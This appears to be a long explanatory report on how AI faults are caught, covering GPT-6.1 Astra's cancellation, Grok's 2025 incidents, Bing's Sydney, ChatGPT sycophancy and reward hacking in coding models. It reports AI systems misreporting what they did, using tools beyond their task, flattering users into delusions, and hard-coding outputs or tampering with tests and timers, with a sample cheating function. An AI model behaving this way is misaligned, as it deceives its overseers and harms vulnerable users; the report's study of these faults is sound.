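OpenAI canceled a major model in September 2026 because of tests before release. The company had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

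Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the Wall Street Journal why the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model did not follow instructions closely enough, used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission, and hid the truth about what it had or hadn't done. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task.

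OpenAI recognised these faults before the public could use the model, and it already knew to look for them. The GPT-6 Astra system card has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, and on whether it deceives users about its code or a broken search tool. OpenAI therefore had ways to measure this kind of conduct and a recent model to compare with, but these would not have helped much with a fault that nobody had thought of.

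Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. The case supports both points. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own test results, but it also set the release standard itself. Another company with the same results might have released the model.

The cancellation also shows why it is hard to judge how well such tests work. A fault that stops a release never reaches the public, so it is unlikely to appear in incident databases built from news reports. Those databases can show which faults the tests missed, but they can't be used to calculate what share of all faults the tests caught.

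## Grok in 2025 and other public failures noticed within hours

Some faults that get past a developer's tests become obvious within hours of release. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had several in 2025. People on Musk's social network, X, can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post, and it replies in public.

### February: an instruction to ignore critics

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, X users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation. They found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder (2025) reported the discovery on February 23, along with xAI's confirmation that it had removed the line.

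Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said a former OpenAI employee had added the line to Grok's prompt without asking anyone. Code reviewers missed it, according to eWeek. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, because xAI let users see its prompts and reversed the change once they objected. He was right that letting users see the prompts had worked, but xAI's own review had failed. The discovery delay is unknown because there is no date for the change.

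Removing the line may not have brought back the old answers. In April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) suggests that xAI was also steering the model by other means, such as further training. Different search results could also have changed the answers.

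### May: off-topic replies about South Africa

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. When people asked about a baseball player's pay or a picture of a dog, Grok began to bring up "white genocide", a false claim that South Africa's white farmers are victims of an organised extermination. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the replies the same day, and CNBC got similar ones in its own tests. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of the old ones.

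xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday, May 15, it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the company's promises. xAI would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and prevent employees from changing them without review. It would also set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

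Critics doubted that xAI's account was complete. Platformer pointed out that Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa, and that xAI had not said who changed the prompt. The account may be true, but it leaves open why the person changed the prompt and whether anyone else approved.

In a less conspicuous failure on May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that the altered prompt may have made Grok sceptical of mainstream sources in general. By May 21 Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about both the Holocaust and South Africa. If the two failures had the same cause, its effects may have lasted longer than the few hours in which Grok kept changing the subject to South Africa.

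### July: sixteen hours of extremist posts

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Saeedy (2025) reports in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* that on July 6 xAI published a rewritten prompt, which included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

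At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software around Grok's model accidentally added an old set of instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and gave a user advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer. It repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in one hour, according to a bipartisan congressional letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3 PM that day, 16 hours after the update.

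The apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, came late on Friday, July 11 (July 12 on the US East Coast). Staff had noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and begun ablations, removing parts of the system to see which removal made the fault disappear. They blamed three lines in the old instructions, which encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, when a thread already contained hate speech, Grok tended to add more.

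This explanation fits Grok's replies to people who were baiting it, but some of its Nazi references came without prompting. Grok had also blamed "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity" on Sunday, July 6, a day before the update, according to The Forward. If the fault began then, it lasted about two days, and the old instructions only made it worse.

The published line about political incorrectness is another possible cause. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. xAI removed the line on the night of July 8, which suggests its staff suspected it too. They later put it back, according to *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. They may have decided from the ablations that it was harmless, or wanted it enough to accept the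 risk.

The Decoder reports that The New York Times tested Grok with successive versions of its prompt and found that by July 11 its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions. Musk had wanted such a shift, so xAI would not have considered it a fault. Grok's praise of Hitler clearly was a fault, but if the same instructions contributed to both, xAI would have had difficulty removing the praise without also weakening the shift to the right.

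Grok 4, which xAI launched on July 9, soon showed faults too. It has no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When someone asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI. On July 15 xAI announced that it had edited the prompts. Willison (2025) found the new lines on GitHub, including a requirement that answers come from Grok's "independent analysis" and an instruction not to trust outside sources about its identity.

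xAI had therefore put a stopgap in place within six days of launch. But the surname problem came partly from the previous week's failure. Deleting Grok's posts had not deleted the jokes about them, and the new model found those online.

### Why people noticed so quickly

Grok's replies were public, so anyone who saw a bad answer to another user could show it to thousands of people. In a private chat, only the user sees the answer, and they can't easily tell whether it reflects a widespread fault or is a single odd reply.

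The May and July faults were also frequent. In May, many people who tagged Grok got a reply about South Africa, whatever they had asked. The first complaint about a one-in-a-million fault, by comparison, can take days or even years to arrive.

People needed no expertise to see these faults. Anyone can tell that a question about baseball is not about South Africa, whereas perhaps only a pharmacist would notice a slightly wrong drug dose. Because the same prompt applied to every Grok reply on X, people began to see the same fault at about the same time, so their complaints were easy to connect and journalists could reproduce the fault themselves. The fault was also easy to stop, since changing that prompt changed Grok's replies to everyone.

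xAI acknowledged how much it relied on the public. While it was deleting posts on July 8, it credited X's millions of users with helping it to identify problems quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports. An earlier chatbot failed under much the same conditions. In 2016 Microsoft released a bot on Twitter, as X was then called, that soon began posting racist and sexist abuse. The company took it offline in less than 24 hours.

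The February fault was harder to see because it affected only questions about misinformation, but users could identify it by reading the prompt. A gradual political shift is even harder to see, and the New York Times had to ask the same questions repeatedly to measure one. After the May incident, Platformer predicted that companies would intervene in chatbots in subtler and more personalised ways. If a chatbot gave each user a slightly different slant, nobody could find the pattern from a single screenshot.

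### Stopping a fault and preventing the next one

In July, xAI noticed the fault faster than it acted on it. Even if staff first saw the bad replies as late as noon on July 8, they left Grok running for another three hours. xAI took longer to explain the failures than to stop them. It said nothing for more than a day in May, and in July it apologized about three days after the shutdown.

xAI did worst at preventing repeats. The May fault began 80 days after xAI reversed the February change, and the July update came 54 days after the May fault. All three involved instructions that xAI's checks before release had failed to catch. On July 21, the members of Congress asked xAI to describe the additional checks it had promised in May.

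Those checks might not have helped in July even if xAI had introduced them all. The company had promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but it said the July fault came from an ordinary software update with an unintended effect. To catch the fault, xAI would have had to test the complete set of instructions that the new software sent to the model.

The promised monitoring team should have had a better chance of catching the problem. The update went out at 11 PM and staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, so either Grok behaved well overnight or the monitoring missed the bad replies. xAI may have had too few people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents described by the Washington Post. The monitoring team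 could have been separate, but a safety team that small would have struggled to test every update to a product with tens of millions of users.

### What publishing the prompts changed

Users had already read Grok's prompt in February, before xAI put anything on GitHub, so the main advantage of publication was that outsiders could now compare versions. On the morning of July 8, hours before xAI disabled the bot, Fortune published *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), in which the programmer Lucas Hansen traced the shift to the new instructions. Hansen, an outsider, had therefore offered a diagnosis within two days of the new prompt's publication, but only for the political shift, not for the praise of Hitler.

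Publishing the prompts helped much less with the worse fault. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed, about offending people who are politically correct, had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the GitHub page by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. Gruber (2025) wrote that publishing the prompts had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after May, and that the company turned out not to publish everything.

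Automatic publication would also have to cover the full text that reaches the model. In July, software added old instructions to the ones xAI meant to use, so outsiders reading a page that listed only the intended prompt would have seen nothing wrong.

Even so, xAI was more open than some competitors. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that xAI regularly published prompts for several Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their main models. xAI may have since stopped, because in April 2026 Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat products.

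### Sydney: a complaint that waited three months

Microsoft's "Sydney", a chat feature in the Bing search engine known by its code name, took much longer to attract attention. Microsoft began testing it in India in late 2020, with earlier models than the one it later launched, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). On November 23, 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that the bot needed to be removed or fixed completely. A customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post, and asked whether it was about Bing.

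Microsoft presented its new Bing on February 7, 2023, and opened a preview to a limited group. The Jakarta Post (2023) reports that by February 15, a Reddit forum was full of stories about the chatbot scolding its testers and lying to them. Microsoft then limited users to five chats per session and 50 per day because long conversations seemed to confuse the bot, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*.

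On February 19, 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft, said Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. The next day the old forum thread drew wider attention, and Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found that it described all of the recent misbehavior. Parakhin later admitted his team had missed some cases.

The forum post came 76 days before the February launch and 89 days before Willison wrote about it. Microsoft told Bloomberg (2023) that it had applied lessons from the earlier tests to the new Bing, and it may well have fixed other problems. But this complaint seems never to have reached the people who could have acted on it. The fault was as easy to see as Grok's, but it appeared in private chats with fewer users, and the public record of it was on a forum whose staff didn't recognise the product.

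### Sexualised images: noticed quickly, restricted slowly

Grok could also edit photographs, and in late December 2025 many people on X used it to undress real people in pictures without their consent. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Computer Weekly reported that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. At that rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 images.

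*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok was publicly removing women's clothes in images on X. Counting from that report, the company had about seven months to act before the surge.

At the start of January, X's Safety account posted a warning to people who used Grok to make illegal content, according to *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026). X did not restrict the tool at that point. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 (Ofcom, 2026). Later that week, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. The prime minister's office said this turned unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether.

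Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. By January 15, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. By then, at least two weeks had passed since the abuse became widespread, and ten days since Ofcom first contacted X. The timing suggests that pressure from governments helped, though X was also facing public anger. xAI had the technical ability to act faster, since it had disabled all of Grok's replies within hours of noticing the fault in July.

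The response may have been slower because the image tool was doing what its users asked. Blocking some edits while allowing harmless ones, such as changing the color of a coat, takes more work than deleting a line from a prompt. But X could have switched off edits of real people while it worked on a better filter. Vergnolle argues that the companies chose to remove safeguards or not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the European Union mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

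In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform despite the restrictions. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, but both harm the people in them.

Regulators intervened quickly but took much longer to reach decisions. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), its case against X was still open on October 14, nine months after it began, and by then covered only X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that the law did not let it investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok app. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 and had not reached a decision by December 3. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

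## Sycophancy: an update withdrawn in days, harms seen much later

Grok's failures offended people, who complained at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that they complained too, and the company withdrew it within five days. But ChatGPT had flattered users more mildly before the update, and OpenAI took much longer to recognise the harm that can build up over weeks of conversation.

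### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that it improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon disagreed. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote, according to the news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

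Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first and paying users later on Tuesday, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports.

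The discovery delay was therefore three days from the start of the rollout, and the stopgap followed within hours. xAI ended Grok's extremist posts faster in July, after 16 hours, but only by switching off the bot's replies on X, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout.

### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing their reactions. Staff called the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

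The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before release, and the three-day delay was the time the company took to believe them.

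OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The testers therefore had only an impression to weigh against good numbers. OpenAI relied on the numbers, and later admitted that this was wrong. The A/B test was especially misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can raise that score.

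After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior or personality problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

### The suspected cause

OpenAI published its explanation on May 2, five days after it recognised the fault. Besides the new reward signal based on users' clicks, the update included changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

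Clicks may explain the sudden increase in flattery but not where it originally came from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The developers trained each model first on example answers, then on people's preferences between pairs of answers. On three tests of sycophancy, the models already scored at least 92% of their later score before preference training began. Preference training did not increase sycophancy in five of nine comparisons, and in the other four it added 4.2 percentage points on average.

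These results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because none of the three models was trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI was explaining a jump in sycophancy between two versions of a much larger model. But the results suggest that removing one bad reward signal would leave much of the sycophancy in place, since a model can learn to flatter from flattering example answers before any user rates its responses.

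### Why flattery gets fewer complaints

Suppose a man shows a chatbot an angry letter he wrote to his sister, and it tells him he is entirely in the right. He has no reason to report the answer, and his sister, who might report it, never sees it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), researchers had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that judges models by ratings and return visits would count the sycophantic one as a success. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the point more harshly in a New York Times interview quoted by Longreads (2025), saying that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation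 like "an additional monthly user".

More flattery doesn't always make people like a chatbot more, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some discussed each decision with an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, and others with one instructed to be more so. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable, but both differences were tiny.

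The two experiments are compatible if people like moderate flattery but notice when it becomes excessive. HH seems to have been excessive for many users, even though it had won the A/B test. Users could also compare it with the ChatGPT they had used the day before, and its sillier answers were easy to share as screenshots. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery through ten small updates, the change might not have been obvious on any single day.

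### How long ChatGPT had been flattering people

Something like this may already have been happening. After OpenAI withdrew HH, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". One of them was the late March version, called GG inside the company, which OpenAI had just put back into service. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. It was more balanced than HH, but by Altman's account it was still too sycophantic.

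GG had therefore been flattering people for about a month before Altman publicly acknowledged it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the measurement of sycophancy to a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. OpenAI had known about this type of fault for much longer than three days, since its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April launch.

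### Weeks of conversation

A single flattering answer about a café does little damage. The more serious cases involve people who talked with ChatGPT for hours a day while it encouraged a false belief or became their main confidant.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or about 20,000 messages per person. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. They may have kept people talking, or they may have come up because the conversations were already long. Many of the participants came from a support group, so their logs show how a delusional spiral develops but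 not how often one happens.

Some of the best known cases began after HH was rolled back, so it could not have been responsible for those conversations. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. It soon told him he was creating a new mathematical framework (Michigan Public, 2026). That month Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets, started discussing with it the theory that the world is a simulation. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) reports that, by his account, the chatbot distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him.

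Other cases began before HH existed. Adam Raine, a California teenager, started talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of them might have become ill anyway, but we can't tell how many from a list of cases like this.

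### Ten months to the first warnings

The first warnings that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that in the same month a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication.

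On May 4, Rolling Stone published an early press report, Klee (2025), *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a teacher from that report, who said her partner had become captivated by ChatGPT within four or five weeks. HH had launched nine days before the report was published, so his trouble must have started with an earlier version.

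OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which gives these approximate delays:

| Event | Date | Months since release |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to Altman, complaint to the Federal Trade Commission | March 2025 | 10 |
| Rolling Stone report | May 2025 | 12 |
| Raine family's lawsuit | August 2025 | 15 |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | August 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI's first figures on how many users are affected | October 2025 | 17 |
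| Lawsuits by eight US states | October 2026 | 29 |

The original GPT-4o may have had less of the fault, or none. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that a series of updates in early 2025 made ChatGPT act more like a friend. If the fault started then, the emails arrived within three months. Even so, OpenAI took another five months to replace the model, whereas it had withdrawn HH after five days.

OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Yet in 2020 the company's staff had already worried about people who became attached to Replika, a companion app that used an OpenAI model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times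 that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Courts are now considering who is responsible. By December 1, 2026, the Habib family's case over the death of a 15-year-old boy was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The boy's father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led to the suicide. The eight states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety and manipulated users to build dependency, and they cite sycophancy as evidence of the manipulation, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The April episode offers some support for the claim that OpenAI valued return visits, but OpenAI also withdrew a version that had increased them.

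### OpenAI's figures and countermeasures

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. The new model flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions, and some users campaigned to get GPT-4o back. OpenAI updated GPT-5 again in October. The company also added reminders to take breaks, sent sensitive conversations to safer models, and began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

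OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap. The figures include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so they don't show how many it harmed. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to count, since even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

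Clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found that it gave 39% fewer undesired answers about severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. In OpenAI's automated test of mental health conversations, 92% of the October model's answers were rated acceptable, compared with 27% for the GPT-5 of August. The test consists of hard cases, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but the August model clearly still needed a lot of fixing. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard checks only with the October update, 17 months after GPT-4o's release.

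Commercial pressure also continued. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Whether the repair lasted

Outside researchers confirm that OpenAI's models improved. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user drawn to conspiracies or grand theories, and copied its messages into the ChatGPT website for 20 turns at a time. Two research assistants graded each reply. On a combined measure of sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behavior, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

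When the researchers repeated the test through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use, GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly as on the website. One model also reversed its behavior between two API tests two months apart. A score for "GPT-4o" may therefore not describe how the model behaved in ChatGPT, or how it would behave a few weeks later.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave each model up to 20 messages of the original exchange, let it write the next reply, and had another model check the reply for 16 kinds of behavior. The results for three generations of OpenAI models were:

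| Share of replies | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | about 21% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional | 32.3% | 50.3% | 15.6% |

GPT-4o was worse than its predecessor on both measures. GPT-5.4 was much less likely to support a delusion than either older model, but no less sycophantic than GPT-4 Turbo. It also discouraged people from harming themselves or others in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The sample is small, and because it consists of conversations that had already gone wrong, these percentages are far higher than they would be in ordinary use.

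Other companies' models have not improved steadily. On the same test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64.1% of the time, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 did so about 70% of the time. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested three generations of Gemini on 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement. Without any special instructions, average sycophancy on a five-point scale rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. It fell with Gemini 3.0, and the best model of that generation scored about the same as the best 2.0 model. This evidence is weaker than the number of prompts suggests, because a Gemini model scored the replies and the five people who checked its scoring were Keough and members of his immediate circle.

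Anthropic measures sycophancy by running about 4,000 automated investigations on each of its own models. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. That's a small improvement on an already low score, though outsiders can't compare these scores directly with results for GPT or Gemini.

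In the broadest comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it. They found no significant trend in this measure of sycophancy since 2024.

The same experiment gives some reason not to exaggerate the damage. On average, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved participants away from their initial inclination, even though the chatbot favored that side, apparently because it also told them things they had overlooked. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. But the conversations were short and concerned decisions such as investments, and the participants were not in crisis.

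Long conversations are still harder to make safe. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. Most tests use far shorter conversations, so they can miss the failures most likely to affect someone who has been talking to a chatbot for weeks.

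## Reward hacking: found by users and outside testers, reduced over generations

A model can raise its score by flattery when people judge its answers, or by cheating when a computer program does. In early 2025, developers and outside testers caught new coding models cheating before release or within weeks of it. Reducing the problem has taken several generations of models, and the newest ones still cheat sometimes.

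### How training on tests can teach cheating

Companies train coding models on tasks that a program can check. The model writes code, the program runs tests on it, and code that passes earns a reward. This is much cheaper than paying an expert to read every answer, but the reward depends only on whether the code passes, not on how it passes.

For example, a task might ask for a function that converts numbers to Roman numerals, with tests that try 4, 9 and 1994. A model that can't work out the general rule could write this:

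```python
def to_roman(n):
    if n == 4:
        return "IV"
    if n == 9:
        return "IX"
    if n == 1994:
        return "MCMXCIV"
```

The function passes all three tests and is useless for any other number. Programmers call this hard-coding or special-casing.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at this task during training. Twelve fail, one works properly, and three cheat by returning the expected values, as above. The four that pass get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. A common type of training algorithm compares each attempt with the average. It makes each passing attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each failing attempt less likely, with a strength of 0.25. It reinforces the honest solution and the three cheats equally, so three-quarters of the reinforcement goes to cheating.

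When a task is easy for the model, nearly all the passing attempts are honest, so training mostly reinforces honest work. Training reinforces cheating most when a task is too hard for the model or a test is wrong. For example, if a test expects "IIII" as the Roman numeral for 4, no correct function can pass it.

Developers can add hidden tests. The function above would fail one that tried 14. But a model may find other ways to cheat, such as editing the tests or altering the program that scores them. It may also keep cheating after release.

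### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a known fault at launch

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It disclosed that the model occasionally wrote code that returned the values needed to pass a test instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests themselves. The model usually did this after failing several times to write a general solution, and it often disclosed the special case in a code comment. Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

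Automated classifiers had found the pattern in training records, but people who tried the model before launch had missed it because it was rare in normal use. Anthropic also checked the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts and found no reward hacking. By the rule of three, the rate for prompts of that kind is probably at most about 3 in 10,000, but this result gives little information about the rate when a programmer repeatedly tries to get a failing test to pass.

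Anthropic knew about the fault and its general cause before releasing the model, so the discovery delay was zero. It changed the training, which reduced the fault but did not eliminate it before launch. It advised customers to use their system prompts to ask for general solutions, and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

Programmers ran into this kind of cheating in their own work in 2025. One complained that when tests failed, an AI assistant had deleted the test file instead of fixing the bug. By May, Anthropic was describing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reward hacking as "particularly pronounced" compared with its predecessor's, which sounds more serious than February's "occasionally". Both descriptions could be accurate, because the fault was rare across all conversations but common on the hard programming tasks that many people bought the model for.

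### What METR found in o3

OpenAI gave METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, early versions of its o3 model, which METR evaluated over 15 days. In the o3 system card, dated April 16, 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that METR had detected attempted reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts. One task asked o3 to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timer so that it recorded almost no time.

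If somebody checks how the model got its score, a fault that occurs in 1% of attempts can be found quickly, since 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

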